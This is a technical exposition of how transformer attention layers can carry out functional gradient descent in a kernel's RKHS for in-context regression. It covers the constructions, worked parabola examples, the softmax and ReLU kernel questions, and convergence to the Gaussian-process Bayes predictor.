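# In-context learning of nonlinear functions as functional gradient descent in attention

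## Background: regression in a prompt, attention and kernels

In-context learning is the ability of a trained transformer, the neural network architecture behind current language models, to predict the output for a new input from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. With different examples, the same network computes a different function. Much of the theory deals with regression, where the experimenter controls the task exactly. The prompt contains inputs x paired with labels y that a hidden function produced, followed by one unlabeled input whose y the network has to predict.

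One explanation of how a fixed network learns from examples in its prompt is that its forward pass, the computation from prompt to prediction, runs a learning algorithm on them. For linear targets, researchers have good evidence that this algorithm is close to gradient descent on a squared error. For nonlinear targets, the explanation is that gradient descent takes place in a space of functions. The nonlinearity inside attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in the prompt, determines that space. If this account holds for trained models, it should be possible to find the algorithm in their weights. How far this can be done for nonlinear targets is still unsettled.

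### The prompt and the loss

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, write the prompt as a matrix with one column per example, the input on top and its label underneath. The new input, or query, fills the last column, with a 0 where its label would go:

$$Z_0=\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_n & x_q\\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_n & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

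The n example pairs are the context. Each input has d coordinates and each label is a single number, so the matrix has d + 1 rows and n + 1 columns. A task is one draw of the hidden function. For example, in linear regression the experimenter draws a random vector w and sets each label to the inner product ⟨w, x_i⟩.

Training minimises the in-context loss $\mathbb{E}[(\hat y_q-y_q)^2]$, the expected squared error on the query label, where the expectation is over both tasks and inputs. Because each prompt has a new function, the network cannot reach a low loss by memorising one function and must use the examples in the prompt.

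In text, an input and its label would normally sit in separate tokens rather than in one combined column. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed that one attention layer can merge neighbouring tokens into such columns. When they trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, its first layer became sensitive to the adjacent token just before the error fell to the level of one gradient step. Assuming combined columns therefore seems harmless, at least in toy regression.

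### Attention as a weighted sum over the examples

An attention layer updates each column by adding a correction to it and keeping the old content, an arrangement that engineers call a residual connection. Write z_j for column j. The key matrix W_K acts on the inputs of the examples, the query matrix W_Q acts on the input of the column under update, and a score function h compares the two results. The value matrix W_V transforms the examples, and the layer adds them up with the scores as weights:

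$$z_j \;\leftarrow\; z_j+\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(W_K x_i,\,W_Q x_j)\;W_V z_i$$

In this literature, "query" means both the unlabelled input and the vector W_Q x_j that every column produces. The sum covers only the n examples. A mask leaves out the last column, so the placeholder 0 never counts as data.

In this formula the labels don't affect the scores, because keys and queries depend only on the inputs. Cheng and colleagues adopt this restriction, which standard attention doesn't have, from earlier work. They point out that the best weights for a single linear layer satisfy it anyway.

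Four score functions matter here. Linear attention uses the inner product ⟨u, v⟩. ReLU attention replaces negative inner products with 0, and exponential attention uses exp⟨u, v⟩. Softmax attention, the usual choice in practice, divides the exponential scores by their sum over the examples, so the weights add up to one. Full transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which transform each column separately. Von Oswald and colleagues handled nonlinear targets by using feed-forward layers to transform the inputs before a linear attention layer.

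### One gradient step in one linear layer

The linear case is short enough to do in full. Take a linear model with parameter vector w and the least-squares loss

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\langle w,x_i\rangle-y_i\big)^2 .$$

At w = 0 the gradient is $-\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate η therefore gives $w_1=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the model's prediction for the query becomes

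$$\langle w_1,x_q\rangle=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\langle x_i,x_q\rangle .$$

The prediction after one gradient step is a sum over the examples, with inner products as weights. Linear attention computes it, up to sign, when W_K and W_Q are the identity and W_V is zero except for −η/n in the bottom right corner, so that only labels pass through. The layer then changes the last entry of the query column from 0 to $-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\langle x_i,x_q\rangle$, and multiplying this by −1 gives the prediction.

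The construction is due to von Oswald and colleagues, whose version also allows a nonzero starting point. Because of the minus sign, the same update in the other columns subtracts the model's current prediction from each label, leaving the residual, the part of the label that the model has not yet explained. The next layer can take its gradient step from those residuals. Each layer updates the data, and the parameter vector w appears nowhere in the network.

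A small example shows how stacked layers improve the prediction. Suppose the hidden function is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and η = 0.2. The first layer computes an implicit slope of (0.2/2) × (2·1 + 4·2) = 1, so it predicts 3 and leaves residuals of 1 and 2 on the examples. The second layer uses these residuals to add 0.5 to the slope, and the third adds another 0.25. The predictions after each layer are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the true value of 6.

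Training produces weights of this kind, at least in the simplest setting. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten-dimensional inputs and ten examples per prompt. After one correction for scale, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of both sets of weights had the same loss as either. The correction is necessary because the output depends on W_K and W_Q only through their product, and doubling that product while halving W_V leaves the output unchanged. Weight-reading, or working out a model's algorithm from its weight matrices as well as its outputs, can therefore succeed only up to such equivalences.

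The linear layer's prediction is linear in x_q whatever the examples are, so it cannot fit a curve. For the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) on the parabola y = x², the sum of y_i x_i is zero, so the layer predicts 0 everywhere. More layers do not help, because the residuals equal the original labels and each further step is also zero.

### Kernels and the spaces they generate

The inner product in the linear prediction measures how similar an example is to the query. Kernels generalise it. A kernel is a function K(u, v) of two inputs that satisfies two conditions, which Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, state as follows. It is symmetric, and for any points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and any real coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_m$,

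$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_i c_j K(x_i,x_j)\ge 0 .$$

Equivalently, the kernel matrix, whose entries are the values K(x_i, x_j), never has a negative eigenvalue. For K(u, v) = uv on the real line, the double sum is $(\sum_i c_i x_i)^2$, so the condition holds. It also holds for K(u, v) = exp(uv), because expanding the exponential as a power series turns the double sum into a sum of squares with positive weights.

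Not every score function is a valid kernel. ReLU scores fail even in the plane. For eight equally spaced points on the unit circle, with coefficients alternating between 1 and −1, the double sum is about −3.3, but a kernel requires it to be nonnegative. Softmax scores aren't symmetric, because their normalisation depends on the column being updated. This is a problem because most real models use softmax.

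Behind every kernel stands a feature map, a transformation Φ of the input such that K(u, v) is the inner product of Φ(u) and Φ(v). For uv the feature map leaves the input alone. For exp(uv), expand the exponential and split each term between u and v:

$$\exp(uv)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(uv)^k}{k!},\qquad \Phi(u)=\Big(1,\;u,\;\frac{u^2}{\sqrt{2!}},\;\frac{u^3}{\sqrt{3!}},\dots\Big).$$

A function that is linear in these features can contain any power of u. Regression with the exponential kernel is linear regression on these features, so it can fit nonlinear functions of u.

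The functions that a kernel generates form its reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. To build it, fix one argument of the kernel at a point x and let the other vary. The result, written K(·, x), is a function attached to that point. The RKHS contains all weighted sums of such functions, together with the limits of those sums, and its inner product sets ⟨K(·, x), K(·, x′)⟩ = K(x, x′). From this follows the reproducing property,

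$$f(x)=\langle f,\,K(\cdot,x)\rangle ,$$

for every f in the space. For a finite sum $f=\sum_i a_iK(\cdot,x_i)$ one can check it at once, since the right-hand side is $\sum_i a_iK(x_i,x)$. The property turns evaluation at a point into an inner product, so K(·, x) is the direction in which a change to f moves its value at x fastest. A gradient step on squared error then adds one multiple of K(·, x_i) per example, which has the same form as an attention update with K as its score function.

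Each kernel has exactly one RKHS, a result that Kanagawa and colleagues credit to Moore and Aronszajn, so choosing a kernel means choosing a space of functions and a measure of their size. For uv the space consists of the lines f(x) = ax, with norm |a|. For exp(uv), *Small Sample Spaces for Gaussian Processes* (2021) gives the scaled powers $x^k/\sqrt{k!}$ as an orthonormal basis. A power series $\sum_k a_kx^k$ therefore belongs to the space when

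$$\|f\|^2=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}k!\,a_k^2$$

is finite. The factorial makes wiggly functions expensive: by this formula sin x has norm 1.08, while sin 3x has norm 64. Both belong to the space, but a method that prefers small norms will need much stronger evidence from the data before it settles on sin 3x.

The exponential kernel can handle the two parabola points on which the linear layer failed, since adding K(·, −1) and K(·, 1) gives e^{−x} + e^{x}, a U-shaped curve. Steinwart (2001), in *On the Influence of the Kernel*, proved that exp⟨u, v⟩ is universal, meaning that functions from its RKHS can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes on any closed and bounded set of inputs. His proof shows that sums and products of the features are again sums of features, then applies the Stone–Weierstrass approximation theorem. Universality does not bound the number of examples a learner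 needs, and Steinwart warns that a learner using such a rich class of functions can always overfit to noise.

### Gaussian processes and the best possible prediction

A regression experiment needs a distribution over hidden functions. A kernel K can define one through a Gaussian process, which is a random function F whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The mean is usually zero here, so the distribution is determined by the covariance between F(x) and F(x′), which is K(x, x′). For K(u, v) = uv, a draw is a line through the origin with a standard normal slope. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their linear layer on tasks drawn from the d-dimensional version, whose kernel is ⟨u, v⟩. For K(u, v) = exp(uv), a draw is a random power series, $F(x)=\sum_k g_k\,x^k/\sqrt{k!}$, with independent standard normal coefficients g_k.

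Once the distribution of tasks is fixed, so is the lowest in-context loss that any predictor can reach. The Bayes predictor reaches it. For squared error it is the expected query label given the context, and for a Gaussian process with noise-free labels the standard formula for conditional Gaussians gives

$$\hat y_q=k_q^{\top}\,\mathbf{K}^{-1}\,y ,$$

where **K** is the kernel matrix of the example inputs, k_q lists the kernel values between each example and the query, and y lists the labels. The formula assumes that **K** is invertible. With noisy labels the noise variance goes onto the diagonal of **K** before the inversion.

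For the exponential kernel and the two parabola points, the formula gives cosh(x)/cosh(1). This curve passes through both points, but it predicts 0.65 at x = 0, where the parabola is 0, and 2.4 at x = 2, where the parabola is 4. The predictor is working correctly, because it averages over all the functions that fit the context, and under this distribution the parabola is only one of them. The prediction is also the function of smallest RKHS norm through the two points, with a squared norm of 0.65, compared with 2 for the parabola.

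That coincidence holds in general. Kanagawa and colleagues set out the known equivalence between the Bayes predictor for a Gaussian process with noisy labels and kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the squared RKHS norm. The two agree when the weight of the penalty corresponds to the noise variance. However, if the RKHS has infinite dimension, a function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside it with probability one. For the exponential kernel, the squared norm of a draw is $\sum_k g_k^2$, an infinite sum of squared normals, which diverges. Kanagawa and colleagues show that under suitable conditions the draws lie in a slightly larger RKHS, so functions in the original RKHS can still approximate the hidden function well.

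The Bayes predictor gives an absolute standard for a trained model's loss, but meeting that standard doesn't show which algorithm the model's weights implement. A program that inverts the kernel matrix and one that takes many small gradient steps reach nearly the same loss.

### Four kinds of evidence

Research on this question uses constructions, lower bounds, training theory and measurements of trained models. In a construction, researchers choose the weights by hand and prove that a given architecture can run a given algorithm. Cheng and colleagues note that in earlier work it is often unclear whether training finds those weights. A lower bound proves that no choice of weights, within a stated class of models, can get below a certain error or succeed with fewer than a certain number of layers or examples. Training theory analyzes the in-context loss and can prove that particular weights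 are a stationary point or a minimum or, in the simplest models, that gradient descent converges to them. These proofs always rely on assumptions about the data. Measurements compare a trained network's outputs and weights with a candidate algorithm, and can establish how closely the two agree on the tasks and model sizes tested.

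## Proof by construction: one attention layer as one step of functional gradient descent

A linear attention layer can take a gradient step because its output is a sum over the examples, weighted by inner products. Cheng and colleagues proved that any kernel can replace the inner product. By their Proposition 1, if a transformer's score function is a kernel K, then with the right weights each layer performs one step of functional gradient descent, which updates a function in the RKHS of K instead of a vector of parameters. The proposition assumes nothing about where the inputs and labels come from. Its proof uses only the reproducing property and an induction over the layers.

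### The gradient of a loss over functions

Let f be any function in the RKHS, and measure its error on the context by

$$L(f)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

The paper omits the factor ½, which only changes the step size. To find the gradient, add a small multiple t of another function g to f and see how fast the loss changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}L(f+tg)\Big|_{t=0}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,g(x_i).$$

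The reproducing property replaces g(x_i) with ⟨g, K(·, x_i)⟩. The right-hand side is then the inner product of g with a single function, and that function is the gradient:

$$\nabla L(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,K(\cdot,x_i).$$

A step of size r against the gradient gives

$$f_{\text{next}}(x)=f(x)+r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,K(x_i,x).$$

Each example adds a copy of its own function K(·, x_i), scaled by its residual. An example that f already fits adds nothing.

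Because of the RKHS inner product, a gradient step on the examples also changes the prediction at the query. The loss depends only on the function's values at the n example inputs. If we treated the function as a list of unrelated values, one for each possible input, a gradient step would correct those n values and leave the value at the query unchanged. In the RKHS, a correction at x_i also changes the function at every other point x, by an amount proportional to K(x_i, x). The kernel therefore contains all of the algorithm's assumptions about how the examples relate to the query.

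With the linear kernel ⟨u, v⟩, the function has the form f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, and the update adds $r\sum_i (y_i-f(x_i))\,x_i$ to w. This is ordinary gradient descent on the parameter vector, so the earlier construction is a special case. With the exponential kernel, the corresponding vector has infinitely many coordinates, but computing them is unnecessary. If f starts at 0, every later function is a weighted sum of the n functions K(·, x_i), so the update needs only kernel values between points in the prompt.

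### The same update in the label row

For the transformer, set the score function h equal to K, let W_K and W_Q be the identity, and choose

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-r\end{pmatrix},$$

where the upper left zero is a d × d block. Write s_j for the entry in the label row of column j. It starts at y_j for an example and at 0 for the query. One layer changes it to

$$s_j\;\leftarrow\;s_j-r\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x_i,x_j)\,s_i ,$$

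and changes nothing else in the matrix.

Let f_ℓ be the function after ℓ gradient steps from f_0 = 0. The claim is that after ℓ layers every example column holds y_i − f_ℓ(x_i) and the query column holds −f_ℓ(x_q). Before the first layer this is true, because f_0 is zero. If it is true after ℓ layers, the next layer turns the entry of example j into

$$y_j-f_\ell(x_j)-r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_\ell(x_i)\big)K(x_i,x_j)=y_j-f_{\ell+1}(x_j).$$

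The same calculation for the query column, with 0 in place of y_j, gives −f_{ℓ+1}(x_q). So the claim holds at every depth, and negating the last entry of the query column gives the prediction of functional gradient descent after one step per layer.

As in the linear construction, the label row stores the residuals that the next gradient step needs, since no column holds the function f_ℓ or its coefficients. Overwriting y_i with y_i − f_ℓ(x_i) loses the original label, but later steps don't need it because, for squared error, continuing the descent from f_ℓ on the original labels is the same as starting from zero on the residuals and adding the result to f_ℓ.

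The minus sign in the query column comes from the same rule. Every label entry equals its starting value minus the current prediction at that column's input, and the query's entry starts at 0. Cheng and colleagues use this in their proof. If the query equals x_i, its column and the column of example i receive identical updates in every layer, so their label entries always differ by y_i. Because the network's raw output is minus the prediction, the paper's in-context loss adds the true label to it instead of subtracting it.

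The mask on the query column matters once there are several layers, because the query's entry is no longer 0 after the first layer. Without the mask, the second layer would treat that entry as the residual of an extra example at x_q with label 0. The mask also prevents the query from affecting the examples' residuals. For a given context, the network therefore applies the same function f_ℓ to every query, although it evaluates that function at only n + 1 points.

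The proof depends on the zeros in the top rows of W_V, which keep the inputs unchanged. Each layer recomputes K(x_i, x_j) from the inputs it receives. If an earlier layer had moved those inputs, the next correction would use functions centred at the moved points and evaluate them at a moved query, so the sum of the corrections would no longer be a descent in a single RKHS. Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper linear models do alter their inputs, by a variant of the algorithm that they call GD++. This has a limited effect on the interpretation of a linear model, because the layer applies one linear map to all the inputs and the prediction remains linear in the original query. With a nonlinear kernel, the same map changes the space of functions. Cheng and colleagues report that trained nonlinear models often transform their inputs in this way, so Proposition 1 describes a restricted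 version of what such a network can do.

The construction also works if W_K and W_Q both equal some matrix B other than the identity, because the scores are then K(Bu, Bv), which is again a kernel. For example, taking B = I/σ turns the exponential kernel into exp(⟨u, v⟩/σ²), where the bandwidth σ controls how sharply similarity falls off. The score function therefore determines the space of functions only up to a linear change of the inputs, which training can adjust.

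### Two points on a parabola

We again use the two parabola points, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), as examples, with query 0 and step size r = 0.3. With the linear kernel, the prediction stays at 0 for every query, no matter how many layers there are.

With K(u, v) = exp(uv), each example has similarity e ≈ 2.718 to itself, 1/e ≈ 0.368 to the other example and exp(0) = 1 to the query. The first layer changes each example's label entry to 1 − 0.3 × (2.718 + 0.368) = 0.074. The query's entry becomes 0 − 0.3 × (1 + 1) = −0.600. The second layer repeats the update with the new residuals, so it adds only 0.3 × (0.074 + 0.074) ≈ 0.044 to the prediction.

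| Layers | Residual on each example | Query's label entry | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.074 | −0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | −0.644 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | −0.648 | 0.648 |

Each layer multiplies the residuals by 1 − 0.3 × (e + 1/e) ≈ 0.074, and the prediction tends to 2/(e + 1/e) ≈ 0.648. This limit is the Bayes prediction under the exponential Gaussian process.

Without the mask, the first prediction would still be 0.600, but the second layer would treat −0.600 as a residual at the query and lower the prediction to 0.46.

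The speed of convergence in the table depends on whether r suits the prompt. If each of the two examples appears three times, the sums in the update become three times as large, and the factor 0.074 becomes 1 − 0.9 × (e + 1/e) ≈ −1.78. The same weights then predict 1.8, −1.4 and 4.3 after one, two and three layers, and the error keeps growing because the gradient descent step is too large. In a transformer, this means that one setting of the weights may work for short prompts and diverge on long ones. Using a smaller r, or averaging over the examples instead of summing, avoids the problem.

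### Fixed weights and normalised steps

There is a wrinkle in the way the paper states its result. Cheng and colleagues define the gradient as the direction of steepest descent among functions of RKHS norm 1, and the step size as the distance to move in that direction. Write R for the vector of residuals and **K** for the kernel matrix of the example inputs. The direction is then

$$g^{*}=\frac{\sum_{i}R_i\,K(\cdot,x_i)}{\sqrt{R^{\top}\mathbf K R}} .$$

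It points the same way as the sum in the update above, but its length is always 1. To move a chosen distance along it, the transformer would need a value matrix containing that distance divided by $\sqrt{R^{\top}\mathbf K R}$, which depends on the inputs and labels in the prompt. The proposition allows this dependence because it fixes the examples before asserting that suitable step sizes exist. In-context learning requires weights that are chosen before the prompt is given and stay the same for every prompt.

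The two algorithms respond differently when the labels are scaled. If both labels in the parabola example are multiplied by ten, the transformer with r = 0.3 predicts 6.00, then 6.44 and 6.48, because its output is linear in the labels. Normalised steepest descent, with a step length chosen to give 0.600 on the original labels, still gives 0.600 as its first prediction for the larger ones, because it moves the same distance whatever the size of the error. It also cannot settle at a minimum, because its steps stay the same length even when the residuals are nearly zero.

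A simple repair is to multiply the same unit-norm direction by the slope of the loss along it, as Wei, Yang and Wainwright (2017) do in *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms*. The square root cancels, leaving ordinary gradient steps with a constant step size. The derivation above used this version, and with it one set of weights runs functional gradient descent on every prompt. The induction in the original paper's proof is valid for this version without change. The constant printed there for g* lacks the square root, which Wei and colleagues include. One line of the proof also has f(x), the value at the query, where the argument needs f(x_i).

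### Softmax as a rescaled exponential kernel

For softmax attention with the same weights as before, Cheng and colleagues obtain the update

$$f_{\text{next}}(x)=f(x)+r\,\tau(x)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)K(x_i,x),\qquad \tau(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{j}K(x_j,x)},$$

where K is the exponential kernel. The label row still stores residuals, since the induction over layers never used the symmetry of K. The only new element is the normalising factor τ(x), which takes a different value at each query.

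A single layer that starts from f = 0 with r = 1 predicts

$$\hat y_q=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,K(x_i,x_q)}{\sum_j K(x_j,x_q)},$$

an average of the labels in which examples similar to the query count for more. Statisticians have known this since 1964 as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, usually with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²). When all keys and queries have length 1, the Gaussian and exponential kernels differ only by a constant, which cancels in the ratio. The bandwidth σ is then the square root of the softmax temperature, as *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) points out. For inputs of unequal length the match is imperfect, because longer example vectors receive extra weight wherever the query lies.

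Unlike linear attention, softmax attention can adjust its bandwidth. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) compares the effect of scaling the key and query matrices in each. In a linear layer, scaling multiplies all the weights by the same number, so the relative influence of the examples stays the same. In a softmax layer, larger matrices concentrate the average on the nearest examples and smaller ones spread it out.

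Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the smoothing view of in-context learning is limited because it considers only one layer. Further layers smooth the residuals and add the results to the prediction. This recursion is known in statistics as L2 boosting. Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2008), in *Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting*, applied it to 50 noisy points from a sine curve, using a Gaussian kernel too wide for the data. The first smooth was almost flat. After 500 rounds the estimate was very close to the true curve, but by 100,000 rounds it had become worse as it fitted the noise. A transformer with a few dozen layers could not imitate 500 rounds, so with a bandwidth this wide it would stop well short of the best fit.

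Whether the softmax update still counts as gradient descent depends on how one interprets τ(x). *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) treats r τ(x) as a learning rate that adapts to the context. The paper studies a single layer with class labels, but the factor is the same, and it is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. This is a fair description for one layer and one query. However, an ordinary learning rate is one number for the whole function, and it changes the speed of the descent but not its limit. On the parabola points, the softmax factor does change the limit. Both labels are 1, so any weighted average of them is 1, and the softmax layers converge to the constant function 1. Without the factor, descent with the exponential kernel takes the prediction at 0 to 0.648.

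An exact reading as gradient descent does exist, at a price. Define a new kernel $K_\tau(u,v)=\tau(u)K(u,v)\tau(v)$, which is valid because the factors τ can be absorbed into the coefficients of the double sum that defines a kernel. Give example i the weight 1/τ(x_i) in the squared loss. A gradient step in the RKHS of K_τ then adds

$$r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\tau(x_i)}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,\tau(x_i)K(x_i,x)\,\tau(x),$$

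and after cancellation this is the softmax update. The loss gives more weight to examples in crowded regions, where the sum of similarities is large. But τ depends on the inputs in the prompt, so there is no single RKHS in which a softmax transformer works. For kernel scores, the score function determines the space before any prompt arrives. For softmax scores, the example inputs help to determine it.

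Normalisation also keeps the softmax prediction unchanged when every example is repeated three times, because the numerator and the denominator both triple. The exponential layers diverged on the same prompt. Cornillon and colleagues show why repeated smoothing is stable. Although the matrix of softmax weights between the examples isn't symmetric, it has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix built from the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel these eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, and the same argument covers the exponential. So with r at most 1, no layer can make the residuals grow without limit.

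Softmax scores can also approximate a linear kernel. When the scores are small, the exponential is nearly linear, so each softmax weight is roughly 1/n plus a term linear in the inner product. Von Oswald and colleagues describe a layer with two parallel attention heads whose outputs are summed. If the heads have opposite scores and value matrices of opposite sign, the constant 1/n cancels and the linear term remains, at least when the example inputs average to zero. A softmax network could therefore run something close to linear gradient descent, so we cannot tell from a nonlinear score function alone which space the network's algorithm uses.

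### Why ReLU scores are not a kernel

In the literature on smoothing, "kernel" is used more loosely to mean any bump-shaped weighting function. That is enough for a single weighted average, but not for stacked layers. Cornillon and colleagues tested the Epanechnikov kernel, a parabolic bump that drops to zero outside a window and whose kernel matrix can have negative eigenvalues. The first estimate oversmoothed the data, as it had with the Gaussian kernel, but repeatedly smoothing the residuals quickly made the estimate diverge. Proposition 1 uses "kernel" in the strict sense, which excludes such cases.

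ReLU attention does not define a kernel in every dimension. Kar and Karnick (2012), in *Random Feature Maps for Dot Product Kernels*, build on a theorem of Schoenberg to show that φ(⟨u, v⟩) is a kernel in every dimension exactly when φ equals a power series with no negative coefficients. The exponential meets this condition, with coefficients 1/k!. ReLU fails it because no power series can reproduce its corner at zero.

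In one dimension, ReLU gives a valid kernel. The product of u and v is positive only when both have the same sign, so max(uv, 0) is the inner product of the features (max(u, 0), max(−u, 0)). On the parabola points, a ReLU transformer therefore performs functional gradient descent, and its predictions approach |x|. In the plane, the kernel is not positive semidefinite, as the eight equally spaced points on the circle show when their coefficients alternate between 1 and −1. Every higher-dimensional space contains a plane, so the same points rule out ReLU for all d ≥ 2.

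A decomposition into waves explains the choice of points. On a circle or sphere, a function of ⟨u, v⟩ splits into components of increasing frequency, and it is a kernel there only if none of their coefficients is negative. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) gives the formula for the ReLU coefficients. The degree-4 coefficient is negative, and equals −1/96 on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions. Eight alternating signs around a circle form a wave with four periods, which picks out the degree-4 component.

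The negative coefficient makes some errors grow in a transformer. If the prompt contains the eight points with labels alternating between 1 and −1, a ReLU layer with r = 0.3 multiplies every residual by 1 + 0.3 × 0.414 ≈ 1.12, so ten layers more than triple the error. A smaller positive r only slows the growth. A negative r would shrink the error on this prompt but increase it when all eight labels are equal. Reweighting the examples, which worked for the softmax update, cannot help here because a positive reweighting of a valid kernel never produces a negative eigenvalue. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Proposition 1 does not apply to ReLU or softmax scores, but they include both in their simulations because these architectures are in common use.

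## Matching the attention kernel to the task: the optimality theorem and its simulations

The construction works with any kernel, so it does not determine which kernel predicts best. For labels drawn from a Gaussian process, Cheng and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that if the score function equals the covariance kernel of that process, the transformer's prediction approaches the Bayes predictor as the number of layers grows.

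### The layers as a geometric series

Let R_ℓ be the vector of the examples' label entries after ℓ layers, so that R_0 = y, and let **K** be the kernel matrix of the example inputs. With a constant step size r, each layer multiplies R_ℓ by I − r**K** and adds $r\,k_q^{\top}R_\ell$ to the prediction, where k_q lists the kernel values between the examples and the query. After L layers the prediction is therefore

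$$\hat y_L=k_q^{\top}\Big[\,r\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}(I-r\mathbf K)^{\ell}\Big]\,y .$$

The sum in brackets consists of the first terms of a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a). Multiplying it by **K** makes neighbouring terms cancel and leaves $I-(I-r\mathbf K)^L$. If $(I-r\mathbf K)^L$ tends to zero, the bracket tends to $\mathbf K^{-1}$ and the prediction tends to $k_q^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}y$, which is the Bayes predictor for noise-free labels.

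The proof uses the Gaussian assumption only at the end, to identify the limit as the Bayes predictor. For other label distributions with mean zero and the same covariance, the limit is still the best predictor that is linear in the labels. A transformer of this restricted kind can't do better, because its scores depend only on the inputs, which makes its output linear in the labels.

The proof also requires **K** to be invertible. The linear kernel fails this condition once there are more examples than input dimensions, because **K** then has rank d. Noise-free labels have no component in the directions where **K** is zero, so the layers have nothing to correct there, and the proof still holds in the remaining directions.

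### Which step sizes converge

In a direction where **K** has eigenvalue λ, each layer multiplies the residual by 1 − rλ. The residual vanishes in every direction exactly when

$$0<r<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, give this condition. The earlier paper by Cheng and colleagues instead prints the requirement that r be smaller than λ_max itself, probably because an inverse went missing. Its last lines also lose a factor r and a minus sign, neither of which affects the theorem.

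The two parabola points, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), show the difference. With exponential scores, their kernel matrix has e on the diagonal and 1/e off it, so its eigenvalues are 3.086 and 2.350. The correct upper limit for r is 2/3.086 ≈ 0.648, but the printed condition allows values up to 3.086. At the query 0, the Bayes predictor gives 0.648, and the predictions are as follows.

| Step size r | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
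|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.644 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| 0.6 | 1.200 | 0.178 | 1.048 | 0.518 |
| 1.0 | 2.000 | −2.172 | 6.532 | −1,011 |

At 0.6 the predictions overshoot in alternate directions but settle eventually. At 1.0, which the printed condition permits, they diverge.

Convergence speed also depends on the small eigenvalues. Equal labels lie entirely in the direction with eigenvalue 3.086, where r = 0.3 leaves 7% of the residual after each layer. Labels of 1 and −1 lie in the other direction, with eigenvalue 2.350, where the same step leaves 30%. The best constant step is 2/(λ_max + λ_min), here 0.368, which leaves 13.5% in both directions. Steps that differ between layers can do better. A first layer with r = 1/3.086 removes the first component completely and a second with r = 1/2.350 removes the other, so two layers compute the exact Bayes prediction for this prompt. In general,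 n layers could invert an n × n kernel matrix this way, but the network's designer would have to know the eigenvalues in advance, and they change from prompt to prompt.

A trained network must use the same step sizes for every prompt. For inputs on the unit sphere, every diagonal entry of the exponential kernel matrix is e, so λ_max is at most ne, and any step size below 2/(14e) ≈ 0.053 is safe for all prompts with 14 examples. For Gaussian inputs, no constant step size is safe for every prompt, because a single long input vector can make its diagonal entry, exp(‖x‖²), arbitrarily large. Longer contexts also lower the limit on the step size. Kang and colleagues prove that, for both the linear and Gaussian kernels, the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to n when the inputs are independent Gaussian vectors of fixed dimension.

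### Noisy labels and a limited number of layers

Proposition 2 assumes that the context contains exact function values. If each label also carries independent noise of variance σ², the Bayes predictor inverts **K** + σ²I, but the layers still converge to the inverse of **K** and so fit the noise. On the parabola points with σ² = 0.5, the best prediction at 0 is 2/(3.086 + 0.5) ≈ 0.558, but the layers' prediction passes this value and converges to 0.648.

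Kang and colleagues handle noise by adding a decay term to each step:

$$f_{\text{next}}(x)=(1-r\sigma^2)\,f(x)+r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)K(x_i,x).$$

This is functional gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors plus σ²/2 times the squared RKHS norm, and it converges to the noisy Bayes predictor when r is below 2/(λ_max + σ²). To apply the decay, a layer needs the current prediction and the label as separate values, but the original construction stores only their difference. Kang and colleagues therefore add three entries to each column and a learnable linear map to each layer. The extra entries also let the network estimate its uncertainty. Running the same recursion with k_q in place of the labels yields $k_q^{\top}(\mathbf K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_q$, the amount by which the examples reduce the variance of the prediction. In trained models with 2 to 32 layers and weights restricted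 to the construction's pattern of zeros, the distance between the predicted and exact distributions of the query label fell roughly as a power of the depth.

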